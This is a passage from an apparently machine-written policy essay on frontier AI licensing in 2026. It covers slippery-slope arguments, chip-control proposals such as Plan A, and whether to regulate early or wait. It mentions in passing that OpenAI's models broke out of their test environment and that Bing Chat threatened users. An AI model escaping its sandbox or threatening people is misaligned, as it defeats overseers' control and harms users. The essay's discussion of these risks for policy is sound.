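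The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same diagnosis from the left. Its author, Adam Conner, concedes that no single step created a licensing system and that another administration might have acted against Mythos in much the same way. He objects to the combination of secrecy and discretion. In his hypothetical example, a president gives the Republican National Committee access to a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" but excludes the Democratic National Committee. Nothing in the public record suggests that this has happened. In October, Conner (2026) added in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with allied governments.

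Four days after the first letter, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested that the "chaotic" ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. In an interview that PYMNTS quotes, Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, said that officials had hired no experts because they had dismissed the risks, and that this lack of preparation had left them with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

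The government describes the events differently. Kessler told the House committee that the June letter resulted from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and denied that a phone call had prompted it. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers thought well of the safeguards. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, saying that the model should stay locked down for a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, presents the framework as a standard version of what companies already did voluntarily.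 OpenAI, for instance, gave trusted defenders early access to its models.

Ball's description fits the facts better than "voluntary" does, mostly because of what Kessler told a congressman who asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler said companies now knew the government had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. If a company risks losing its product by declining, it needs permission. Nobody knows how far the threat extends, since no company is known to have refused a request since June. A court might well reject the legal theory behind the threat.

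### Danger or a grudge

Some observers doubt that Fable 5's abilities explain the June letter. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during their dispute over military uses. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that some people suspected a connection to that dispute because it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. Transformer also found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

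The best evidence for this view is that the government's stated reason was weak. If cheaper models could do everything in Amazon's report, removing Fable 5 protected nobody from the jailbreak. The government took no public action against those other models. The best evidence against this view is that officials also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI was on good terms with the administration. The quick reversal also makes an attempt to destroy Anthropic seem less likely, since the government could have kept the controls in place for months.

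Hostility may better explain why the government treated the two companies differently than why it intervened at all. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution three days after its own. But Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request to wait, which could also explain the difference.

### Ten days and eighteen days

People who make a slippery-slope argument oppose a first step because they think it makes a later, worse one more likely. Both supporters and critics of this argument can cite the events of 2026.

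| Restriction | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on Fable 5 | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| Export control on Mythos 5 | 12 June | Partly on 26 June, fully on 30 June | 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 8 July | 12 days |
| Clearance of early-access partners | By 25 June | No known end | At least 12 weeks |

People who fear a slippery slope have a better example in the 2018 Act than in Trump's June executive order. A compulsory control followed the order's promise of voluntary ones within ten days, but Lutnick's power came from the Act, and he could have sent the same letter without the order. Congress wrote the Act to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and eight years later officials used it to take a commercial product away from Americans. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes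 the step as an expansion from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model. The executive order became part of the slope only afterwards, when Kessler tied the voluntary path to the threat of export controls.

The control ended after 18 days, which supports those who think controls can be undone, but few regulations disappear that fast. The restrictions immediately and visibly hurt a very large number of customers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) was among the analyses warning that they would help Chinese competitors. The company also had something to offer in return for lifting them. Because the control was only a letter, Lutnick could end it with another letter, without a vote in Congress or a new regulation.

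The formal restrictions were all gone by mid-July, but the government kept some of its influence over AI developers. It has not withdrawn its claim that using a model can count as an export, so it could send a similar letter at any time. Anthropic's promises of early access remained in place after the control that led to them ended, and the clearance of partners continued for months. A developer preparing a new model in September still had to deal with officials before launching it.

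Supporters of a licensing law can also conclude that the government imposed controls without a statute, leaving Anthropic without the published standards, deadlines and right of appeal that a statute could have provided. Opponents can accept this and still worry that a licensing law would be hard to undo, since Congress would have to repeal or amend it. Lutnick's quick withdrawal of his letter is weak evidence of how long that would take.

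## What is the slippery-slope argument, and when is it a good one?

An opponent of AI licensing may accept that testing a few frontier models would do no harm, but still oppose it because of what might follow. Tests for six models could lead to licences for sixty, then to a register of every powerful computer, and finally to officials deciding who may use AI and for what. Someone making a slippery-slope argument opposes step A on the grounds that it will lead, through further steps, to Z, which would be very bad.

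Logic textbooks usually list the argument among the informal fallacies, which are errors in what an argument assumes rather than in its logical structure. LibreTexts' *Slippery Slope Arguments* defines it as a claim, made without clear evidence of how, that one step will unavoidably lead to bad results. Every slippery-slope argument is then a bad one, because the lack of evidence is part of the definition. The University of Arizona's *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives a more helpful example. It is reasonable to say that more car accidents will probably raise insurance rates, but not that they will lead the government to outlaw driving. Both claims predict a consequence, and they differ only in how likely it is.

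The philosopher Douglas Walton thought textbooks were too harsh on slippery-slope arguments. Walton (1992) argued that such an argument, used correctly, can shift the burden of proof, so that whoever proposes the first step has to explain what would stop the later ones from following. Walton (2015) still found that scholars' definitions of the argument disagreed, and that none was precise enough to help people evaluate real cases.

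### How one law makes another more likely

The American law professor Eugene Volokh gives the most useful account for policy. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might like, ends up "materially increasing the probability" that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. B doesn't have to be inevitable, and the line between A and B can be perfectly clear. He argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* that the risk depends on whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line where you would.

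Voters will often accept a first step and reject the next. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no police cameras on street corners, 40 per cent want ordinary cameras, and 30 per cent want cameras with face recognition. The middle group can vote with the supporters of face recognition to install cameras, and then with the opponents of cameras to block face recognition. A slide happens only if the first step changes how somebody votes on the second. Volokh describes several ways in which it can.

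The first step can make the next one cheaper. In another of his invented electorates, 20 per cent of voters oppose all cameras, 20 per cent want only ordinary ones, and 60 per cent want face recognition as well. In each of the last two groups, three in ten people think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets only 42 per cent and fails, while a proposal for ordinary cameras gets 56 per cent and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and 60 per cent vote to add face recognition. By voting for the cameras, the people who wanted only ordinary ones have helped bring about the outcome they like least.

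A register of AI chips could have the same effect. Compiling it would be expensive, because officials would have to find the chips, hire inspectors and check the owners' reports. Once it existed, a later government that wanted to cut off a company it disliked could look up where the company's chips were. Volokh's own example is gun registration, which would help police find the guns if Congress later banned them. Gun registration may also make search warrants easier to get, because a judge could treat an entry in the register as grounds for one.

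Laws can also change what people believe. Most people have no time to study whether a drug is dangerous, so they reasonably treat a ban by Congress as some evidence that it is. Volokh conjectures that this effect is stronger on subjects that seem to need expert judgement and on which few people have firm opinions. If Congress licensed frontier models, voters who knew little about AI might conclude that any powerful model is unsafe in unlicensed hands, and support licences for smaller models too. People also forget why a law was passed. Congress might require approval for models because some can help hackers, and ten years later a politician might cite the law as proof that the government is entitled to approve the answers models give.

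A new law can create a group that benefits from extending it. The private verification organisations in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would earn fees from compulsory testing and have reason to lobby for more of it. A law can also shrink the opposition. Volokh imagines a population in which half the people own guns. Four-fifths of owners and a quarter of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, so 52.5 per cent of the population is against it. If a law requiring costly safety classes gradually reduces the share of owners to 40 per cent, opposition falls to 47 per cent, even though the rate of opposition within each group is the same. A ban on new open-weight models could likewise reduce the number of people who build on such models and would fight further restrictions.

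Finally, people may evade the first law, which may create demand for a stricter one. Suppose it takes 55 per cent of the vote to change the law on marijuana. A strictly enforced ban would get 50 per cent and fail, but a lightly enforced one would get 60 per cent and pass. Once people are openly breaking that law, another 20 per cent, who never wanted a ban, may decide that strict enforcement is better than contempt for the law. Strict enforcement then passes with 60 per cent, and a proposal to make marijuana legal again gets only 50 per cent and fails.

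Compute thresholds are prone to this kind of evasion. A developer could train a model just below the limit, and a chipmaker could design a chip just outside the legal definition. Legislators who were lukewarm about the original rule might still prefer a broader rule to one that companies openly avoid.

Volokh's electorates show that slides are possible but don't show that they are common. He notes that confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says nobody can be sure that registration helped to cause it, and he calls for historical and statistical research. He also points out that refusing a modest step can backfire if it angers a public that wants something done. Noah Smith predicts that regulation of AI agents will follow the first mass murder committed with one. If he is right and no moderate law is in place by then, Congress might rush to pass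 an extreme one.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a licensing law could lead to a state monopoly on AI through four further steps, and that each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the one before it has happened. The chance of reaching the end is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of reaching the end state is only 24 per cent. People who make slippery-slope arguments often overlook this because a chain of plausible steps sounds plausible as a whole.

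The multiplication can also understate the chance of reaching the last step. It is correct only if each 70 per cent is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened, and steps often have a common cause. Suppose the country is equally likely to have a restrained government, which takes each step with a probability of 50 per cent, or a grasping one, which takes each with a probability of 90 per cent. The average is still 70 per cent, but the chance of all four steps is now the average of 0.5⁴ and 0.9⁴, which is 36 per cent. Alternative routes raise it further. If two independent routes each have a 24 per cent chance of leading to the same monopoly, the chance that at least one does is 42 per cent.

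Neither 24 nor 36 per cent is yet an argument against the first step. The country might end up with a state monopoly on AI even if Congress never passed a licensing law, for instance because the military took over the leading company in a crisis. What counts against the law is the difference it makes:

increase in risk = (chance of Z if we take step A) − (chance of Z if we don't)

The first step is worth taking if its own benefit is greater than this increase multiplied by the harm of Z. The table assumes a 24 per cent chance of Z after the first step, a harm of 100 units from Z, and a benefit of 5 units from the step itself.

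| Chance of Z without the first step | Change caused by the first step | Expected extra harm | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +19 points | 19 | No |
| 15% | +9 points | 9 | No |
| 20% | +4 points | 4 | Yes |
| 30% | −6 points | −6 | Yes |

In the last row, the first step makes the bad outcome less likely. A moderate law might do this by keeping a frightened Congress from passing an extreme one. The verdict changes at a baseline of 19 per cent, and nobody can estimate the real baseline for AI that precisely. But it is clearly not close to zero, because the Commerce Department took two models off the market in June 2026 without any licensing law.

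Someone making a good slippery-slope argument therefore names a mechanism, gives some reason to think it will operate, and compares the result with what would probably happen anyway. People have made at least three such arguments about AI, predicting that controls will expand, that governments will abuse them, and that the controls will hold back civilian uses while military uses continue.

### Plan A and the fear of a "global panopticon"

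In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to jointly limit how fast AI advances. Each government would need to know where all the advanced chips are, so that neither would have to trust the other. Critics called the chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The blogger Scott Alexander answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026), which lists the rules and compares them with American controls on medicines such as the sedative Xanax.

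| Plan A's rules for AI chips | Rules for controlled medicines |
|---|---|
| Chip factories register with the government and accept inspection | Drug factories do the same |
| Buyers register, accept inspection and need permission to resell | Pharmacies register, accept inspection and record each sale in a state database |
| Data centres register and prove that they are secure against cyberattack | Pharmacies prove that they are secure |
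| The United States or China can eventually halt the chips at any time | None |
| Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of training runs, and can prove which code they are running | None |

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a critic of chip controls in general, who had a leading role in advising the federal government on AI chip exports, explains the fear that such controls will expand. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can follow it to the power station and ignore the people who use the electricity. AI chips are useful for almost anything that computers do, so an inspector who wants to stop only the dangerous uses has to know what the users are doing. The critic spent months looking for a technical way to detect dangerous computation while keeping everyone else's private,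 and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

The critic argues from this that strict compute controls would give whoever ran them enough power to create a permanent authoritarian society, especially while democracies are weakening. The essay accepts milder measures, such as some export controls and rules requiring sellers to verify their customers' identities. So it objects to the severity of a regime like Plan A, and it gives little reason to think the milder measures would turn into one.

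In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, described how controls on AI training could expand. Computer gamers also use the processors that train AI, and in 2023 they had more of them than AI developers did. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet and train a model together. A government serious about limiting training would therefore eventually have to monitor home computers too, which is Volokh's evasion mechanism applied to hardware.

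### Alexander's defence of the chip rules

Alexander mainly replies that governments already regulate many industries this closely without becoming tyrannies. He separates the direct harm a rule does from the indirect harm of enforcing it. Banning cocaine directly harms people who enjoy it by stopping them from getting it. Enforcing the ban also led to unannounced police raids, street searches and drug cartels. He argues that critics who call Plan A dystopian must mean the harms of enforcement, and that the rules on controlled medicines have produced few of these. A month's supply of Xanax, for example, costs $14. Doctors and patients put up with forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but people who have nothing to do with Xanax hardly notice the rules.

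He concludes that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation. These figures are a guess. In a footnote, he gives his own estimate as a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert's as 20th to 95th, and that of Anthropic's model Claude Fable as 60th to 97th. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power is falling by 30 per cent a year.

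The comparison with medicines is a good answer to the claim that registering and inspecting factories leads to a police state. But the same federal law, the Controlled Substances Act, covers both Xanax and cocaine, so this kind of system can lead to mild or harsh enforcement. Enforcement stayed mild for Xanax largely because most people who want it can get it legally. How harsh chip enforcement became would depend on how many buyers the rules shut out and how hard those buyers tried to get around them. Smugglers already move advanced chips into China despite today's export controls, though a deal that China had signed would remove some of the demand for smuggled chips.

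The comparison is also weakest for the powers that critics have most reason to fear. Nobody can remotely disable a bottle of Xanax, but a government that could remotely halt every advanced chip in a data centre would have an unusually easy way to punish the data centre's owner. The percentile scale measures how annoying the rules would be for the industry, so it is a poor guide to how a government might use such a switch.

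Alexander has better figures on home computers than Howard had in 2023. An H100, one of Nvidia's chips for data centres, costs about $40,000, so people don't own one unknowingly. The largest successful training run spread over many sites reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could assemble that many in secret.

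Plan A does allow controls to expand, though. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, governments might have to put it under a cap-and-trade system or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander thinks manufacturers would probably redesign the chips before any tax on them was needed, and stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Still, a slippery-slope argument can fairly cite the plan itself as evidence that controls on data centres could extend to household electronics.

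Plan A would also ban companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander considers this a real loss of freedom, although he doubts that anyone will still give models away once they cost $10 billion to train. To keep power from concentrating, the plan would require developers to publish their research, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

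Alexander then concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it, such as compulsory publication. This objection is stronger than the one about a panopticon because it doesn't depend on a long chain of steps. Legislatures often amend bills, and the companies that would have to publish their research would lobby against that requirement.

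Alexander's last reply is that he expects all of Plan A's disadvantages to arrive soon anyway, "for stupid reasons", and would rather get its benefits too. According to him, the Trump administration introduced several chip controls in January 2026. Chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, certify the physical security of their customers' customers, and submit chips to outside laboratories for testing. He says none of Plan A's critics had objected to these controls. He also points out that companies already monitor conversations with chatbots. Months before a user killed eight people in Canada in February, about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to report that user to the police. Plan A would stop consumer AI services from keeping records of users' conversations.

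Alexander adds that liberty is also at risk if nobody slows the race. He expects one company to win, and then either to merge gradually with its government or to fight it for control. On this view, Plan A lowers the risk of dictatorship, as in the last row of the table of baselines. That benefit depends on Congress and its successors adopting the whole plan, which he doubts they will do. He does not expect any government to adopt it before 2028 or 2029, and until then he wants only cheap, reversible preparations.

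### Abuse and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The second argument is that officials will use controls on AI for purposes unrelated to safety. Its best-known evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted a right to withdraw its service if it believed the military had broken the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

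Dwarkesh Patel thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have refused those terms. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines Elon Musk selling satellite internet to the military under a Democratic president while reserving the right to cancel if he decided a war lacked Congress's approval. No army could depend on such a supplier. Patel objects to the government threatening the company with two laws Congress had written for other purposes, instead of buying from somebody else. The power to name a company a supply chain risk came from a 2018 defence bill and was meant to keep the Chinese company Huawei's parts out of American military equipment. The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when President Truman needed to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running for the Korean War.

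Patel argues that if officials stretch laws like these to control AI companies, they will stretch a law about AI even further. He points to AI safety terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk". A president could call a model manipulative because it criticised his tariffs, or a threat to national security because it refused to help with mass surveillance. A model trained to refuse unconstitutional orders could count as an autonomy risk. Patel's precedent is the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word for years, with a secret court's approval, to justify collecting the records of every phone call in America.

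This is the most persuasive of the three arguments because it needs only one step, and that step has precedents. An official who already has the power to block a model needs no further law to misuse that power. But the same evidence shows that the government can put pressure on AI companies without any AI statute, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Patel lists other means a president could use, such as permits for power stations, antitrust cases and contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic's chips and money. A licensing law would make this kind of pressure quicker to apply and perhaps easier to defend in court.

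The risk of a slippery slope depends heavily on how Congress writes the definitions. The July text of the FRONTIER Act measures harm in casualties and dollars, and it would be hard to argue that a chatbot's opinion of tariffs could contribute to injuring more than 50 people. Amodei's plan is easier to stretch, because one of its grounds for blocking a release is loss of human control, which is close to the "autonomy risk" that worries Patel. Volokh argues that a firm constitutional right can make modest regulation easier to pass, because people who fear the next step can rely on the courts to stop it. By that reasoning, if the law clearly barred officials from blocking a model for its political opinions, some people who share Patel's fear could support safety tests.

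Refusing to regulate AI would not protect citizens from surveillance either, as Patel's own arithmetic shows. America has about 100 million security cameras. Using an AI model to look at one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, at 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens. Patel assumes that prices fall tenfold each year, which would cut the bill to $300 million two years later. Falling costs would therefore make mass surveillance easier even without a first law regulating AI. He expects open-weight models to be good enough for the job by 2028, so the government wouldn't need Anthropic's consent. He accepts that some regulation of AI is inevitable and could help companies coordinate on safety, but admits that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a would-be despot couldn't use.

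### Civilian limits and military exemptions

The third argument comes from nuclear history. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), who writes about economics and technology, observes that governments regulated nuclear technology strictly and cracked down on civilian use, yet still raced one another to build the most dangerous weapons ever made. As a result, he says, at least one side in every major geopolitical flashpoint has nuclear arms, while the nuclear power industry is "worse than stagnant". He expects AI regulation to slow progress overall but to speed up military uses, propaganda and predictive policing relative to other uses.

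Tabarrok attributes this to politicians' incentives. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so governments discount it, as he thinks they do with debt and climate change. They do care about military rivals and small, well-organised groups at home. When Sam Altman told senators about the dangers of AI in 2023, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news, and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks.

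Successful campaigns can also backfire. In the 1970s environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Tabarrok complains that oil and gas projects now have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, and highways have exemptions that high-speed railways lack. He thinks organised industries would win similar exemptions from an AI permit system.

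The nuclear example supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. Civilian rules did not cause the arms race, which began before there was any civilian industry to regulate. Governments would have built bombs even if they had left reactors unregulated, so regulation may have made almost no difference to the number of weapons. The history does show that strict civilian rules can coexist with unrestrained military programmes, and a law that exempted military AI would repeat that pattern. Civilian and military AI may be harder to keep separate, though, because the Pentagon buys models from the companies that serve civilians, and rules that slowed those companies would also slow its supplies.

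In the discussion under Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and later helped to write the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that supporters of regulation know governments often fail, but think an unregulated race would probably end worse. He had himself thought the most likely outcome was that companies would capture their regulator, so he didn't want more regulation of every kind. He favoured rules that would make developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. He thought such rules would reduce the danger of totalitarianism. Another reader asked why anyone should trust companies that care about next quarter's profit more than governments that care about the next election. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the future, since a retiring farmer who has exhausted the soil gets less for the farm when he sells it.

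In the same discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo attributed part of the disagreement to different estimates of the danger. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80 per cent may accept a risky remedy. For someone who puts it at 10 per cent, strong regulation could add more danger than it removes, by making a totalitarian government possible or by handing the technical work to officials who do it badly. The two might reach opposite conclusions about regulation even if they agree on how likely the first controls are to lead to more extreme ones.

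### Howard's claim about undoing the effects

A slippery slope matters more if the steps along it can't be reversed. Howard wrote in 2023 that the effects of regulating the development of models, rather than their use, "may turn out to be impossible to undo". He was responding to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licences to enforce them.

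Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as a pen manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use its pens to write a blackmail note. A regulator who insisted on safety would therefore have to limit the public to a restricted service, like a chatbot. People inside the companies would still have the full model and could use it to extend their lead by building better models faster than anyone outside. Others would try to get access by theft, bribery or taking over the licensing board, which Howard thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. By the time the public wanted to repeal the law, those who benefited from it might be too powerful to dislodge.

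This is an extreme form of Volokh's mechanism, in which a law creates its own constituency. The argument is coherent, but it depends on AI becoming powerful enough for a lead in models to turn into political power, and on licensing being the main cause of that lead. The high cost of training already keeps most people from building frontier models. Howard would instead regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure and protect sensitive sites such as chemical laboratories. He argues that a model can do no harm until somebody uses it, but that claim has become harder to defend since OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.

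### Jumping down the slope

A critic within the AI safety community used the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" for hastening a bad outcome that one has predicted. The critic was replying to an essay by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence soon, but had argued that if the American government was determined to race China, it should at least try to win. The critic asked why someone who opposes a race would urge a careless competitor to run faster. Their explanation was that people who think in abstractions see that a situation tends towards some bad end, become annoyed with anyone who isn't moving towards it, and then help it along because they want to be right. A defender of Mowshowitz replied that he was only showing people who already believed in the race what their belief required, which is a legitimate way to argue.

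People can easily make the same mistake about regulation. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. Someone who accepts that prediction may start designing a government project to develop it, and so make such a project more likely. Opponents of regulation can make the mistake too. Howard wrote that only bombing data centres and monitoring every computer in the world could achieve the safety that the white paper promised. A reader who believed him would have to choose between no controls and total ones, and would rule out regulation that reduces a risk without eliminating it.

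Alexander comes close to the same mistake when he says that the disadvantages of Plan A are coming anyway. If that is true, the plan adds little harm, and the calculation comes out in its favour. But that forecast has to describe what would happen if nobody campaigned for the plan. If the campaign makes a ban on open-weight models respectable, and Congress then passes the ban without the rest of the plan, the plan's supporters can't say the ban was coming anyway.

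## Which closes off more options, regulating early or waiting?

Howard feared that nobody would be able to undo the effects of regulating AI development. Supporters of early regulation fear the same about waiting, because by the time a government decides to control a model, copies of it may be on millions of computers. Both fears can be right, since a law and a technology can each make a later choice impossible or very difficult.

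### Collingridge's dilemma

The sociologist David Collingridge described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a government could easily change a technology's course but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that late control is also politically hard, because the technology attracts people with an interest in its survival, who obstruct control.

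The dilemma has exceptions, and *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it isn't a true dilemma. For example, Americans had depended on cars for decades before the federal government required seat belts in new ones in the 1960s, and the car industry adapted. But nobody can add a safeguard to an AI model file that strangers have already copied, whereas a carmaker can add a belt to next year's cars. A closer parallel may be a pandemic, the comparison made in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025). Closing a border works best before the virus has spread, when officials know least about it, and no longer works by the time they have better evidence.

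### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a precise version of the case for caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that flooding a valley for a dam gains 100 if the valley proves ordinary and loses 80 if it proves precious, with even odds. Flooding it now gains 10 on average, so a simple calculation favours the dam. But suppose a survey will settle the question in ten years. The government can wait and flood the valley only if it proves ordinary, which is worth 50 on average, or 35 after subtracting 15 for the delay. Waiting is better by 25, because a government that has already flooded the valley can't use the survey. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice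 open "option value", or "quasi-option value" in this setting.

People on both sides of the AI debate can use this result. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that a policy's costs may be irreversible, as well as the benefits at stake. Option value supports controls if releasing a model is the irreversible step, but it supports waiting if passing a licensing law is. Climate economists face a similar choice. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is best when people learn slowly and the climate could tip quickly.

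### What early licensing could close off

Open-weight development is the option that early regulation is most likely to close off. Since a developer can't withdraw or fix a model that people have already downloaded, a strict licensing law would amount to a ban on open-weight models above its threshold. The law would soon affect these models, which trail the best models by around three months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander expected open-weight models to take six to twelve months to match Fable and Mythos.

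The size of the loss is much less certain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that both attackers and defenders could use. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers who can't download it take about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, for example by theft, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, 61 per cent of these attackers but only 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute, so restriction would hold back defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But it would also hold back casual criminals, who have few other ways to get a comparable model, and it would avoid irreversible losses. Each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, is best under some assumptions. The acquisition rates are also assumptions,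 so the model is mainly useful for identifying what a regulator would have to measure.

Open-weight models might disappear even without a licensing law. Alexander points out that most of them come from a few Chinese companies, which spend over $100 million training a model and then give it away, and that the Chinese government is growing more sceptical.

Small competitors have less to fear, at least at first. Belfield expects frontier rules to cover five to ten of the biggest companies, each training a frontier model once or twice a year, and compliance to cost a small fraction of development. But if computing costs fall 30 per cent a year, as Alexander estimates, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $17 million in five years. A $5 million safety review would add 5 per cent to the cost of that run today and 30 per cent in five years. Belfield wants the threshold for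 regulation to rise over time to prevent this, so the danger to small companies depends on whether officials raise it.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that legal risk discourages innovators. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. The effect is large, but it comes from liability rather than licensing, and patent counts do not measure how many useful devices patients lost.

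The evidence that licensing would harm research outside licensed companies is mostly conjecture. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes the case through short invented stories. In one, a regulator approves large computing requests from defence contractors but refuses a small group that wants to study how models work internally, because the procedures suit big, familiar applicants. In another, a company's safety team has to spend its time on a minor face-recognition flaw that the rules cover, so it can't investigate a dangerous ability that they don't. Both failures are plausible, but invented stories aren't evidence of how common they would be. The June 2026 controls are a small real example, since they cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff from its two newest models.

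Companies also withhold information from researchers when no law requires them to share it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report explaining why.

A domestic lead is the hardest item to assess. In another of the invented stories, a frightened United States shuts down its AI companies. Researchers move to India and Australia, and within four years AI is as advanced as before, but in countries that care less about safety. That is an argument against a ban, but a licence with a 30-day review would use up about a third of a three-month lead, and it would delay only the release, since the developer could train its next model in the meantime. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early regulation gave compliant countries lasting advantages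 in nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology. But the countries that wrote those rules were mostly ahead already, so the rules may have contributed little to those advantages.

### What waiting could close off

The most certain item on either list is that nobody can take back published weights. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the models are that developers publish while governments wait. If open-weight models stay three months behind the best models, then by the end of a two-year wait the public could download models that do almost everything the best models could do 21 months into it.

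Businesses and customers may also come to depend on unregulated systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and in some countries over half the population uses AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using chatbots even if these turn out to harm learning. The usage figures show that many people would object to a late restriction, but not that it would fail. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for 18 days, most customers could switch to another model. A rule that removed every comparable model would be much harder to maintain, because customers would not have that option.

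*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the history of consumer products, energy and the internet to support acting early, and concludes that governments have important early windows for making policy. But these three cases were chosen for their lessons, so they can't show how often late regulation fails. The report's praise for seat belts also counts against its case for acting early.

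Waiting could give AI companies time to gain political power. Casper and colleagues compare them with tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which delayed regulation by promoting biased research and insisting that the evidence was too uncertain. They also cite a survey by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the academic computer scientists it covered had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. This is fairly good evidence that companies can influence what people know about AI, but weaker evidence that they would block a law, since Anthropic and Microsoft were both asking for compulsory testing in 2026. Companies may be more likely to shape the law to suit themselves, which they could also do if Congress acted early.

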